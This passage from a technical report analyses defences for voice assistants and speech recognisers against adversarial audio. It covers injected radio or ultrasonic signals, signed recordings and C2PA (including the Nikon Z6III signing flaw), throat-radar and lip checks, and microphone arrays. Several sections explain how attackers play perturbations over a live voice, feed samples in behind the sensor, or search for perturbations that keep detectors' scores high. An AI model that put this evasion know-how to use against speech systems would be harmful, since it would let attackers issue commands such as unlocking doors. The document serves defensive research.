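where *r*² stands for its low-frequency part only. The product of *s* and *r* stays at radio frequencies, so the filter removes it, and the square of *s* is too small to matter. Subtracting the second output from the first leaves *a*₁*s*, the real speech.

The result depends on how closely the circuits match. If the dummy's wire picks up 5% less of the radio signal, its squared output is about 10% too small, and a tenth of the false speech remains. This 20 dB reduction would stop many loud injected commands, but it might not stop a perturbation that still works at a tenth of its original strength.

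A dummy without a membrane gives no protection against ultrasound or light, because both enter through the membrane. To detect ultrasound, the device would need a receiver that picks up frequencies above 20 kHz and ignores speech. Yan and colleagues list extra receivers of this type as a detection method, but their examples protect motion sensors, not microphones.

### Random challenges

A defender can also test a sensor by doing something unpredictable and checking the response. PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015, does this for active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. An ultrasonic parking sensor, for example, emits a pulse and times its echo. PyCRA switches the emitter off briefly at random moments. During each pause, the sensor should measure nothing, so any remaining signal must come from another source. An attacker can't predict the pauses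 and needs time to notice each one.

The defence therefore works reliably only if the sensor samples at least as quickly as the attacker can react. Suppose an attacker needs 20 microseconds to notice a pause and stop transmitting. A sensor that samples every 100 microseconds may miss the attack, because the attacker can fall silent before the next sample. To detect it reliably, the sensor has to sample at least every 20 microseconds, or 50,000 times a second.

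Shin and colleagues raised this objection in 2016, arguing, according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, that PyCRA would need a very high sampling rate and a lot of computation to reach the attacker's physical limits. Yan and colleagues likewise say that more capable attackers may overcome the scheme, though it would make attacks much harder. The pauses are therefore not a general guarantee, because an ordinary sensor may not react faster than specialised equipment. They may still stop an attacker who transmits without watching for them.

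A more basic problem is that a microphone is a passive sensor. It emits no signal of its own, and the device can't randomly switch off the people whose speech it records. Playing a test tone through a smart speaker's own loudspeaker wouldn't help because, as in the two-room example, the microphone would record the tone with or without an attack. A parking sensor measures the echo of a signal it sends, so a challenge to the echo tests the measurement itself. Speech isn't a response to the test tone, so checking the tone doesn't show where the speech came from.

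*Ghost Talk* describes a challenge that works because the defender can influence what the sensor measures. A pacemaker can stimulate the heart, and for a short time after each contraction the heart tissue can't contract again. If the pacemaker detects a beat during that time, the signal is false. A microphone can't use this test because there is no comparable period when a person can't speak.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe another scheme, which Rasmussen helped to develop, that does work with passive sensors. The device switches the sensor itself on and off in a secret pattern:

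1. For each measurement, the converter takes *n* pairs of samples.
2. In each pair, the sensor is on for one sample and off for the other. A secret random bit decides which comes first.
3. The "off" samples should be close to zero, and the "on" samples should be close to one another.

An attacker who adds a voltage to the wire has to guess all *n* bits correctly to leave both patterns intact, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With eight bits, the chance is 1 in 256 per measurement, and an injected word lasts for thousands of measurements.

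The test would require a high sampling rate for audio. With eight bits, measuring speech 16,000 times per second would require 256,000 samples per second. The test must also tolerate ordinary noise, so it would miss an injected perturbation that stays within that tolerance.

More importantly, the scheme checks only the wiring. A radio signal on the wire remains when the sensor is off, so the scheme can detect it. False speech produced by ultrasound or light at the membrane would disappear when the microphone was off, just as real speech does, and so would pass the test.

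### When two identical microphones agree on a false signal

Adding a second microphone does not make the attack harder if the two are identical and receive the same interference, because both will produce the same false speech. For ultrasound, each microphone's output is *a*₂*V*²*m*. Two microphones of the same model have nearly the same *a*₂, and two microphones close together on a phone may receive nearly the same *V* from a source a few metres away.

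Many gyroscopes contain a second, identical vibrating mass so that the sensor can subtract unwanted vibrations, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite research showing that they remain vulnerable to ultrasound. Xiao and colleagues describe interference that arrives through the power supply. It can spread to all the redundant sensors, so adding more of them doesn't help.

Two identical microphones will record different signals if the attack reaches them unequally. A narrow beam of light may hit only one. If ultrasound arrives at the second microphone with half the amplitude, the false speech it records has a quarter of the amplitude, a difference of 12 dB. A real voice from the same direction and distance would differ by only about 6 dB. Microphone arrays can use such differences to detect attacks, but the differences disappear if the attack reaches both microphones equally.

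A second microphone is harder to fool if it is deliberately chosen to differ from the first. Suppose it has the same ordinary gain, *a*₁, but only a tenth of the non-linearity, *a*₂. Both microphones then record a real voice at the same level, but speech injected by ultrasound is 20 dB quieter in the second, even if the ultrasound reaches both with equal strength.

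## What a recording signed by trusted hardware proves

Even a microphone that resists ultrasound, light and radio must pass its samples to software and networks that an attacker may control. A recording device can protect the samples from that point on by signing them. If somebody adds a perturbation later, the signature no longer matches the audio.

Let *x* be the recorded samples and *m* the details that go with them, such as the time of recording. The device hashes *x* and uses a private key *k* to compute a signature:

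σ = Sign(*k*, hash(*x*), *m*)

Anyone with the matching public key can hash the received samples and check them against σ. A successful check proves only that someone or something with access to *k* signed exactly these samples and details. Whether the samples came from a microphone depends on the design of the device.

### From the converter to the signature

*Signing Right Away* describes a design that protects the data all the way from the sensor to the signed file. It's for cameras and works as follows:

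1. The sensor and the main processor prove their identities to each other with cryptographic keys. A part without a valid key can't join.
2. The sensor encrypts each frame and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that it computes from the data and a secret key. It also numbers the frames, so an attacker can't send an old one again.
3. The processor checks the tags and numbers in a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that the ordinary operating system can't read or alter.
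4. Software in this area decrypts the frames, converts them to a format such as JPEG, and hashes the result.
5. It signs the hash and the accompanying details with the device's private key, which the protected area generated and never releases.

The signed details identify the device that made the file and the firmware it was running, and they show whether the sensor passed the identity check. They can also include a time and place from protected hardware. The device's software supplies most of these details, so a verifier can confirm which firmware signed a file but still has to trust that the firmware works correctly. *Signing Right Away* therefore goes too far in concluding that the verifier doesn't need to trust the device's software.

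The prototype computed authentication tags for camera frames on a programmable chip, but it did not include the design's protected area for keys and signing. Each frame took about ten million clock cycles, so processing 30 frames per second would have required a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, which was too fast for that circuit.

Speech would take much less processing than images. If each pixel is about one byte, the prototype needed roughly four cycles per byte. A second of speech is 32,000 bytes, so the same circuit would need about 0.1 million cycles per second.

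The microphone is harder to authenticate. A digital microphone with its own converter could hold a key and tag its samples, but it would tag injected signals along with real speech. A simple analogue microphone has no processor to prove its identity, so the device has to accept whatever voltage arrives on the wire.

For live audio, the chip that *On-Device Watermarking* would place directly after the converter has to keep up with the sampling rate, but it doesn't have to sign each sample separately. Adding a typical 64-byte signature to every two-byte sample would make the stream 33 times as large.

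Because signing happens this early, the signature applies to a version of the audio that nobody normally hears. Phones suppress noise and compress recordings, and after either step the audio no longer matches the signature. The proposal is to keep the signed original available so that people can compare it with the edited version. This comparison can't reveal a perturbation from the room, because the original is captured at the converter and already contains it.

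### A voice terminal from 2006

Researchers have already worked out much of this for telephone calls. In 2006, Hett, Kuntze and Schmidt's *Security and Non-Repudiation for Voice-over-IP Conversations* described a way to sign an internet call so that a spoken agreement could serve as evidence.

Signing every packet would have added more than 100 bytes to each 44 bytes of audio. The software instead collects one second of packets, hashes each one, and signs the list of hashes. Each list also contains a hash of the previous signed list, and the lists for the two directions of the call refer to each other. Removing or moving a second of the conversation later breaks this chain.

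The caller signs only the packets that the recipient reports receiving, so a dishonest recipient could remove a word from the signed recording by claiming that its packets were lost. Hett and colleagues therefore recommend ending the call if more than 1% of packets are lost. They estimate that an attacker could then forge at most the last two seconds. A recipient can still cut off the end of a call, because the part before the cut remains correctly signed.

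One demonstrator ran as a separate program between the phone and the internet. It signed the packets that the phone sent, so it could not check whether they came from the phone's microphone.

They proposed closing this gap with a trusted voice terminal, which would contain a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys and records which software the device has started. As the device boots, each component hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip then signs the results for the other party, who compares them with the values for approved software. This procedure is called remote attestation.

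According to Hett and colleagues, the only attacks left would be on the chip itself or on the "analogue audio channel". A perturbation can still enter through that channel, which includes the room and the microphone.

### Signing in an ordinary application

Most signing software signs whatever audio it receives from the operating system, so it is closer to the 2006 demonstrator than to the trusted terminal.

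An attacker can replace the data before it reaches the signing application. *Signing Right Away* describes commercially available adapters that convert a computer's video output into the signal a camera sensor would send. An attacker could connect one to a phone's circuit board and play a synthetic video into it, and a signing application on the phone would produce a valid signature. On a computer, an attacker may not need hardware, because software can present an audio file as microphone input.

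Storing the signing key in secure hardware doesn't prove where a recording came from. ProofCapture, a recording app by a small developer, hashes the audio in the app and signs the hash with a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected area of Apple hardware. The key is hard to copy, but the Enclave receives only the hash, so it can't check the audio's source.

Young and colleagues likewise argue that secure signing in general has to protect the inputs as well as the key. They consider this manageable on current phones because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's restrictions, keep applications apart, and report whether the expected signing program is running unmodified. A PC is much harder to secure because its owner has administrator access, so developers would have to move parts of their applications into protected areas and build secure channels from the sensors.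 A signed audio recording from a phone with its restrictions intact can therefore be considerably better evidence than one from a laptop, even if both signatures are valid.

### C2PA and its support for audio

A stranger can check a signature only if the device and the checking software use the same format. C2PA, a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, provides one. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the signed record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file.

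The record is called a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements such as "this camera created this file", and a hash that ties them to the content. The device or program that made the manifest signs all of this. C2PA distinguishes three results of a check:

- A file is *well-formed* if software can read it without syntax errors.
- It is *valid* if the signature matches the data, was made within its permitted period, and has not been revoked.
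- It is *trusted* if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on a list of approved ones.

"Trusted" here refers to the certificate rather than the sound. C2PA (2025) itself calls the system "not a cure-all for misinformation" and says it complements fact-checking and forensic work.

The standard covers audio files as well as images and video. In August 2026, *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) announced that Google was releasing its C2PA software as open source. Nearly 40 Google products had used the code on tens of billions of generated files, some of them audio. That is evidence of wide support for the format, but a label on generated audio is not evidence about whether microphones sign recordings. Truepic's *Devices & hardware* advertises secure capture of audio, photos and video, but the best-documented hardware signers are cameras.

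Anyone can also delete a C2PA manifest. A recording without one may still be genuine, since most existing microphones don't sign anything. A voice assistant could reject unsigned audio only if every legitimate source were known to sign. If the audio passes through a telephone network, the assistant would also need a digest that tolerates transcoding, because C2PA's exact hash does not.

### Three claims and the failures that break them

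People can read a valid signature on a recording as support for three different claims, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | What has to hold | Failure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity:** nobody has changed these bits since the device signed them | Only the device can use its key | A stolen key |
| **Origin:** the bits came from this device's sensor | Nothing else can supply samples to the signing software | Samples fed in behind the sensor |
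| **Scene:** what the recording seems to show really happened | The sounds in the room came from their apparent sources | A loudspeaker in front of the microphone |

The verifier can observe little, as the earlier three-sample example shows. The perturbation in that example changed speech samples of 100, −40 and 60 to 103, −42 and 61.

An attacker who steals the signing key can sign altered samples himself. If he instead alters the samples between the converter and the signing software, the device signs them for him. If he plays the perturbation in the room, the converter produces the same samples and the device correctly signs them. In all three cases, the verifier receives the same audio with a valid signature.

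Researchers have shown that signing keys can be stolen. The security firm ElcomSoft extracted keys from the firmware of Canon cameras in 2010 and Nikon cameras in 2011, defeating both companies' authentication systems, according to *Signing Right Away*. C2PA warns that someone with a stolen key can attach a valid manifest to any file until the people checking it learn that the key has been revoked. The thief can't impersonate other signers, though, so the damage depends on how many devices share the key.

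C2PA also describes attacks that insert samples after the sensor, giving the example of an attacker who injects data between a camera's lens and its processor. The authenticated link in *Signing Right Away* would stop this attack, but it would not stop someone from playing adversarial audio into the microphone through a loudspeaker.

These attacks also differ in difficulty. Extracting a key takes expertise, but the attacker can then forge any number of recordings from anywhere. Feeding in samples usually requires control of a particular device. Playing a sound requires only a loudspeaker within range of the microphone, so the easiest attack targets the claim that a signature supports least.

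Signing still helps investigators trace perturbations. If the key is safe and the link from the sensor works, a valid signature rules out changes to the file after signing. An investigator who finds a perturbation in such a recording therefore knows to look in the room or at the microphone rather than on the network.

### How a Nikon camera signed pictures it had not taken

In 2025, a photographer broke the origin claim on Nikon's Z6III camera without stealing a key or opening the device. The Z6III was the first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, a C2PA signing system intended mainly for media organisations and creators. Nikon added support in firmware 2.00, released on 27 August.

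PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the photographer, Adam Horshack, took a memory card with a picture from a camera that didn't sign its files and put it into a Z6III that did. He then used the multiple exposure mode, which combines two shots into one. He selected the picture on the card as the first shot and took the second with the lens cap on.

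Combining a picture with a black frame adds nothing to it, so the camera produced a copy of the imported picture and signed it. The signed copy passed verification in an online tool. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* traces the flaw to the camera's failure to check that the imported picture was authentic.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release. A day later it announced that it was suspending the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Horshack then used Nikon's raw format to encode an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, and his camera signed an exact digital copy of it.

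Cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures after Nikon suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon also invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance, which affected honest photographers as much as Horshack.

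Even then, his forgeries kept passing, because the available checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned this check on, his images failed, as they should. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

A sound recorder could have the same flaw. Many recording programs let users add a new track to an existing one. If a signing recorder allowed this with imported files, a user could import a perturbed recording and record a few seconds of silence as a second track, and the device would sign the mixture as if it had captured all of it.

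### What trust in the hardware rests on

Remote attestation would not have exposed the Z6III forgeries, because the camera ran Nikon's own firmware and attestation would have correctly reported that the approved software was running. C2PA (2024) describes attestation as a way for software to prove its identity and the security characteristics of its device, and proposes adding such proofs to signed files. These proofs would help against an attacker who modifies the firmware, but not against the manufacturer's own mistakes.

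A verifier therefore depends on the manufacturer's competence as well as its honesty. C2PA's Conformance Program partly addresses this dependence by checking products before they can claim to follow the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that the program began with two security levels and that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one. Young and colleagues want certificates to reflect these levels, so that verification software can treat a signature from a well-protected phone differently from one made by an ordinary program.

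What a certification proves depends on what was tested. Shostack + Friends, a blog on threat modelling, reviewed C2PA's account of possible attacks and found that it lacked a list of the threats each type of manufacturer has to address, such as key extraction for camera makers. For a microphone, such a list would have to include every route by which samples can reach the signing software: imported files, Bluetooth headsets, virtual audio devices and test modes. An outside laboratory could try each route with known samples and see whether the device signs them. Passing would show that the known routes are closed, but a manufacturer can miss one, as Nikon apparently did with the ordinary menu option that Horshack used.

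A factory that installs private keys can also keep copies, and a buyer can't tell whether it did. Generating the key inside the chip avoids this if the chip's maker is honest. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* reports work on cameras that keep their keys in trusted platform modules, and claims that nobody can extract or clone the keys. That is a strong claim for any physical device, but such a chip clearly protects keys better than the firmware from which ElcomSoft read them.

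The parts around the chip matter too. Someone who repairs or resells a device could replace its sensor, which is why *Signing Right Away* requires the sensor to authenticate itself. An analogue microphone has no equivalent check, so a laboratory would have to open the device to notice a replacement. Testing one unit also doesn't prove that a different unit, used to make a disputed recording, is in the same condition.

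If every device has its own key, an authority can revoke a stolen one without affecting other devices. But people could then link all the recordings from the same device, which might endanger a journalist's source. Sharing a key among many devices protects privacy but makes a theft far more damaging. *On-Device Watermarking* suggests a compromise in which each chip has several keys of its own and picks one at random for each recording.

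It also suggests keeping the chip's design proprietary and requiring manufacturers to obtain a licence, as Blu-ray player manufacturers must. The certificate authorities would then know who makes the devices. But keeping the design secret would make independent inspection harder, and the Nikon flaw was found because an outsider could experiment freely.

C2PA lets an authority revoke the signatures a device made after a certain date without revoking earlier ones. If a thief stole a key in June, recordings with a trusted time-stamp from May can stay valid. This didn't help Nikon's customers, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

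The time-stamp has to come from someone other than the thief. Canon warns that its cameras take the capture time from their internal clocks, which may be wrong, and its system adds time-stamps from independent authorities. An independent time-stamp shows that the file existed by a certain moment, but not when it was recorded, so if a device stays offline for a week, the recording time is uncertain by a week.

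### A loudspeaker in front of a signing device

Better hardware strengthens the integrity and origin claims but not the scene claim. ProofCapture's developer states that if someone plays AI-generated audio into the microphone, the app will sign it "like any other sound". C2PA gives a visual equivalent, a photograph of a television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, but the viewer mistakenly believes that the event took place in front of the camera.

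Cameras can partly guard against someone recording a screen by measuring distances and including them in the signed record, because a screen is flat and most real scenes have depth. TV Tech's *Key Components of Sony’s Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video* reports that Sony's system uses depth measurements to check that a camera photographed a real subject, and now does so for video as well as still pictures.

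The same method doesn't work for sound, because a loudspeaker, like a person, is a solid object at a real distance. *On-Device Watermarking* suggests training models to recognise the traces that loudspeakers leave in a recording, and argues that this is easier than recognising all AI-generated media. That may be true when the whole recording is replayed speech.

A perturbation played from a loudspeaker while someone is talking is harder to detect. The voice is live, so the recording should pass a test for live speech. A test for any loudspeaker sound might detect the perturbation, but it would also react to a television, a ringing phone or the other side of a video call. Even if it did react, the signature would still be valid and the recording accurate, because a loudspeaker was playing in the room.

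## Checking the microphone against a second sensor

A device can also measure aspects of speech that sound from a loudspeaker barely affects. When someone talks, their throat vibrates, their mouth moves, and their voice reaches the device from one direction. A perturbation played elsewhere in the room doesn't move the person's throat or mouth, so measuring those movements gives a reference from before the perturbation entered the signal.

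Whether the comparison detects the perturbation depends on how much of the speech the second sensor measures. A microphone on the speaker's collar would record the whole voice, but a throat sensor records only part of the sound that makes up a word.

### How throat vibrations relate to recorded speech

Speech usually starts as a buzz from the vocal folds, which open and close 100 to 200 times a second. The throat and mouth then shape this buzz into vowels and consonants. Lenz, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Speech Production Model for Radar*, model what a radar and a microphone each pick up:

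neck surface: *n*(*t*) = *k* · *x*(*t* − τ)
microphone: *s*(*t*) = *K* · *x*′(*t*) ∗ *h*(*t*)

Here *x* is the position of the vocal folds and *x*′ its rate of change, *k* and *K* are constants, and τ is the time the vibration takes to pass through the neck. The filter *h* describes the shape of the throat and mouth, which turns the same buzz into "ah" or "ee". The radar's equation doesn't include *h*.

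To compare the two signals, the software estimates *h* from a short stretch of speech and removes its effect to recover *x*. Lenz and colleagues tested this on 66 people, who sat 25 cm from a radar in a sound booth, held a vowel for five seconds and read eight sentences. They measured the distance between the spectra of the radar and microphone signals, where zero means identical. The distance averaged 4.59 for the unprocessed speech and 3.97 after the conversion.

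This improvement is statistically clear but only 13%, so the signals still differ considerably when nobody is attacking. The researchers also sampled both signals 2,000 times per second, which leaves out everything above 1 kHz. The radar is unreliable for sounds such as "s", which are made without vibrating the vocal folds.

A defender therefore can't find a faint perturbation by subtracting the throat signal from the recording. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech in some frequency band changes the level of that band by less than 0.3 dB, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between the throat signal and the recorded voice.

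### How VoxAnchor matches words to the throat

VoxAnchor, the radar system by Han and colleagues, makes a coarser comparison. It checks whether the recorded words are the ones the speaker's throat produced:

1. A radar sends short pulses at about 77 GHz towards the throat and records the echoes. The wavelength is about 4 mm, so if the skin moves 10 micrometres closer, the echo's phase (its position in the wave's cycle) shifts by about 2 degrees.
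2. The software picks out the reflection that vibrates at 100 to 200 Hz, which separates the throat from the jaw and collarbone. It corrects jumps in the phase, fills short gaps between groups of pulses, and filters out slow movements such as breathing.
3. The radar and the microphone have no common clock. The software looks for the moment when each signal stays above a threshold for at least 10 milliseconds, takes this as the start of speech, and lines up the two starts.
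4. It converts both signals to mel spectrograms and cuts them into segments of 300 milliseconds, about the length of a short word.
5. One neural network processes the audio and another the radar signal. A further stage looks for parts of one that correspond to parts of the other. For each segment, the system then calculates how similar the two results are, and a low score indicates a forgery.

Training raises the scores of pairs of audio and radar signals from the same moment and lowers those of mismatched pairs. It also rewards signals that match after a small time shift, so that slight misalignments don't matter.

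Han and colleagues first tried a simple correlation between the two signals. The correlation fell sharply when a whole sentence was missing but barely changed when someone altered a single word. It also failed to detect when a sentence was replaced with one that had a similar rhythm.

### VoxAnchor's error rates

The researchers recorded 21 volunteers reading four texts, with the radar and a clip-on microphone 25 cm in front of them. They then made 1,800 forgeries by deleting words and sentences from the audio or replacing them with others of similar length.

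They report equal error rates. A higher threshold rejects more forgeries but also more genuine recordings, and the equal error rate is the error at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. VoxAnchor's rate was 1.7% when the audio and radar signals came from randomly mismatched recordings, and somewhat higher for edits:

| Forgery | VoxAnchor | Comparison with lip movements | Best audio-only detector |
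|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deleted | 2.7% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| Sentence replaced, same speaker | 4.1% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Word deleted | 3.0% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Word replaced, different speaker | 4.2% | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Word replaced, same speaker | 4.7% | 18.7% | 32.7% |

The last row is the most impressive. When the new word is in the speaker's own voice, the audio contains little evidence of the change, but the word still doesn't match the signal from the throat. In these tests, the same people supplied the training and test recordings. When Han and colleagues instead held out four speakers at a time, the error rates stayed low, at about 2% for deleted words and slightly more for replaced ones.

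They also replaced the person speaking with a loudspeaker, 25 cm from the radar. The system accepted fewer than 5% of replayed recordings at each of three volumes, and almost no synthetic speech, while accepting over 97% of genuine speech. The radar can distinguish a loudspeaker from a throat because the loudspeaker's membrane vibrates at all the frequencies of the sound it plays, while skin damps the higher ones.

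Accuracy falls quickly away from this set-up. The equal error rate was below 5% up to half a metre but above 30% at one metre. At 25 cm, the rate rose to 20.9% when the speaker was 45 degrees to the side and to 40.8% at 60 degrees. Head turns made little difference, but vigorous arm gestures raised the rate to 22.8%. So the system could suit an oral examination at a desk, one of the uses its designers suggest, but not a smart speaker used from across a kitchen.

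Han and colleagues assume that the radar can be trusted and that the attacker knows how the system works but not the networks' parameters. They argue that forging a radar echo to match a particular sentence would be technically difficult. This is plausible, but they didn't try to forge one.

### Commercial claims and sensors on the jaw

OriginStory, a company developing microphones with an extra sensor, proposes a similar check at the moment of recording. Its *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording* describes a device that measures the sound together with the movements of the vocal folds and mouth, confirms that both come from the same person, and marks the audio as human. The listener would see an icon, which the company calls "fool-proof evidence".

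The company also claims an error rate below 0.004%, or one in 25,000, but gives no sample size. Even with no errors, it would need about 75,000 independent recordings to establish such a rate with 95% confidence. The company's chief executive, Visar Berisha, is a co-author of the radar model by Lenz and colleagues, so that work isn't independent support. In 2026, he co-wrote an article in the trade magazine RedTech that described the hardware, with a radar next to the microphone, as still in development.

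In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) used motion sensors on a helmet's straps to identify the wearer by how their jaw moves. They recorded 43 people talking while sitting, walking and climbing stairs, and the median equal error rate was 1% or lower in every condition. Ineza and colleagues assumed that an attacker could already imitate the victim's voice perfectly, so they tested only forged movements, which came from other people or from videos of the victim.

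### A live voice with a quiet perturbation

All of these systems look for speech that the person in front of the sensor didn't produce, but an attack doesn't have to add any. Suppose someone says "good morning" to a voice assistant while a loudspeaker across the room plays a quiet perturbation that makes the assistant hear "Unlock the door". The person's throat vibrates for "good morning", and anyone listening to the recording hears the same words. VoxAnchor would find that the words match and would probably accept the recording.

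The jaw sensors would correctly identify the wearer, and OriginStory's icon would correctly indicate a human voice, but neither result would show whether the audio had been perturbed. Han and colleagues tested edits, replay and synthetic speech but not perturbations added before capture, and Ineza and colleagues tested only forged movements. OriginStory's figure is only for recognising human speech.

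The same problem arises if the attacker adds the perturbation in software. Han and colleagues did not test software attacks separately, reasoning that the radar would detect no one speaking. That is true if the attacker supplies the whole recording while the room is silent. But if malicious software adds a perturbation to the microphone's samples while the user is talking, the radar detects throat movement that matches the words.

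One of their experiments suggests that a loud perturbation could affect the score. When they added background noise only 5 dB below the speech, the average equal error rate for edited words rose to 17.3%. But they count this as a fault, since a useful system has to accept genuine speech in noisy places. Making the system more tolerant of noise would probably also make it less sensitive to perturbations.

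The experiment closest to this case is in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021). A volunteer spoke while a nearby MacBook played a perturbation meant to make a speaker recognition system mistake the volunteer for someone else. The microphone was 1.7 m away. The attack succeeded every time when the volunteer and that person were of the same gender.

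The perturbation raised the word error rate of a speech recogniser by only 3.55%, compared with 10.40% for an earlier method. The words remained almost as recognisable as before, so a throat sensor check that compares words would have very little to detect. The researchers also tested a detector for replayed audio, which rejected adversarial recordings more easily when a loudspeaker played both the speech and the perturbation than when a live person spoke. They didn't use a throat or mouth sensor, but the result shows why a check's success against replayed audio is weak evidence that it would detect this attack.

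A defender could instead compare the speech model's transcript with measurements of the speaker's throat or mouth. The lip-movement method in the table above does roughly this, transcribing the audio and the lip movements separately and then measuring how much the two transcripts differ. If a perturbation turns "good morning" into "unlock the door" in the audio transcript, the lip transcript will still be closer to "good morning".

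That makes this method more promising than VoxAnchor here, even though it did worse on edited recordings. The defender has to use the transcript from the model under attack, because another recogniser might transcribe the audio correctly, leaving no mismatch to detect. The method also can't detect an attack on speaker recognition that doesn't change the words.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) provides some evidence that video can help detect adversarial examples, using a score for how well the sound and the lip movements match in time. The score doesn't depend on a change in the transcript. However, the examples targeted a recogniser that uses video as well as sound, so the result may not hold for a faint sound played in a room.

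### Listening for a second direction

A microphone array might detect the loudspeaker itself. The sound of the perturbation usually arrives from a different direction than the voice, so it reaches the array's microphones with different delays. For two microphones 10 cm apart, the delay between them is

(0.1 / 343) · sin θ seconds

where 343 m/s is the speed of sound and θ is the angle from straight ahead. A voice from straight ahead reaches both microphones at once, and subtracting one signal from the other removes it. A sound from 30 degrees to the side arrives 0.15 milliseconds apart, and at 1 kHz, 88% of its amplitude remains after the subtraction. From 3 degrees, only 10% remains.

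In a real room, the voice never cancels completely, because the microphones aren't identical and the voice's echoes arrive from other directions. Suppose the voice leaves a residual at −20 dB. The table gives the amount by which a 1 kHz perturbation would raise it:

| Perturbation relative to the voice | Loudspeaker 30° from the talker | Loudspeaker 3° from the talker |
|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 14 dB | 1.1 dB |
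| −15 dB | 5.4 dB | 0.1 dB |
| −30 dB | 0.3 dB | Less than 0.01 dB |

A defender who knows the usual residual to within 1 dB needs a rise of about 1.7 dB to be sure. Only the two louder perturbations at 30 degrees raise it by more than that. Those levels are realistic, since Li and colleagues' birdsong-like perturbations were 5 to 15 dB below their volunteer's voice. An array might have detected attacks of that kind, provided the loudspeaker was well to one side. Like waveform subtraction, it would have a much better chance during pauses in the speech.

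The attacker can best respond by putting the loudspeaker directly behind the talker or close beside them. A television to one side would cause the same rise, as it would with a collar microphone.

Researchers have mostly tested microphone arrays on other attacks. Zhang and Ji use five microphones to detect ultrasonic commands, which reach the microphones at different levels mainly because the device's body partly blocks the sound. These differences in level also indicate the attacker's direction.

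Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, use a microphone array to distinguish live voices from replayed ones. They point out that detectors relying on audio alone become less accurate when the surroundings change. If a live person is speaking, the correct classification is "live", whatever else is playing.

Chen, Yuan and Liu (2022), in *Securing IoT and Edge Devices under Audio Adversarial Attacks*, cover the widest range of attacks. They describe an array detector for replayed and synthetic speech, hidden and inaudible commands, and adversarial examples, with a training method that adapts it to new rooms. Their project also included a study of short perturbations that work on arbitrary speech, and they list attacks on live speech as a research aim. But they present this work in a poster without accuracy figures or sample sizes, and they don't state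 whether they tested the detector on a perturbation played over a live voice.

### When two checks fail together

Adding a second sensor is worthwhile only if the attacker can't control both and if the two checks tend to fail on different recordings. Suppose a device accepts a command only when both a throat check and an audio detector approve it. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of attacks that each check misses, and their errors are independent, both miss

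*m*₁ · *m*₂

of the attacks. Two checks that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, or one attack in 400. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the share becomes

*m*₁ · *m*₂ + *r* · √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

| Correlation between the errors | Attacks that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checks' misses nearly triples the number of missed attacks, and at a correlation of 1 the extra check catches no additional attacks. The extra check can still cause false alarms. If each check rejects 5% of genuine commands and the errors are independent, the device will reject 9.75% of them.

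Background noise disturbs a microphone but not a radar, as Lenz and colleagues note, which helps keep the two sensors' errors independent. Distance affects both, however. When a speaker steps back from the device, the radar echo weakens and the voice becomes quieter relative to other sound in the room, so both checks become less reliable.

An attacker can also create the correlation. If the radar and the microphone send their data through the same operating system, an attacker who controls it can replace both streams with a matching pair from an earlier recording. Both checks would then miss the attack every time. Han and colleagues exclude this attack. Having each sensor sign its data would make the attack harder, but only if the attacker can't use the signing keys.

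A system with two sensors may still make only one check. VoxAnchor combines its radar and audio signals into one score, so an attacker who can fool the network that computes the score doesn't need to tamper with the radar. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, warns that detectors of live speech often rely on machine learning models, which attackers can also exploit. An adaptive attacker could search for a perturbation that changes the transcript and keeps VoxAnchor's score high. Keeping the network's parameters secret makes this search harder, but attackers have often succeeded without them, as Liu and colleagues did against commercial transcription services.

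Both miss rates in the product must also come from the attack being assessed. Suppose an audio detector misses 20% of perturbations and a throat check misses 5% of replayed recordings. Their product, 1%, does not apply to a perturbation played over a live voice. If the throat check accepts nearly all such recordings because the person really did say the words, the two checks together still miss nearly 20%.

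## Detectors and filters that need no clean recording

A defender who has only the received audio can alter it slightly and check whether the speech model still gives the same transcript. If a person really said "How is the weather?", rounding the samples a little more coarsely rarely changes the transcript. A perturbation is usually more fragile because the attacker tuned it to push one model towards one phrase, and a small alteration can undo that tuning. The defender therefore compares two transcripts instead of two recordings. The defender can also get the second transcript by running a different speech model on the unaltered audio.

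Neither test requires a recording from before the attack. A perturbation already in the room will be in both the received audio and the altered copy, but this doesn't matter because the tests measure only how easily the transcript changes. They can therefore detect perturbations that cancel out when the defender compares the audio with a reference taken after capture. They can't distinguish an attacked scene from a natural one that sounds exactly the same.

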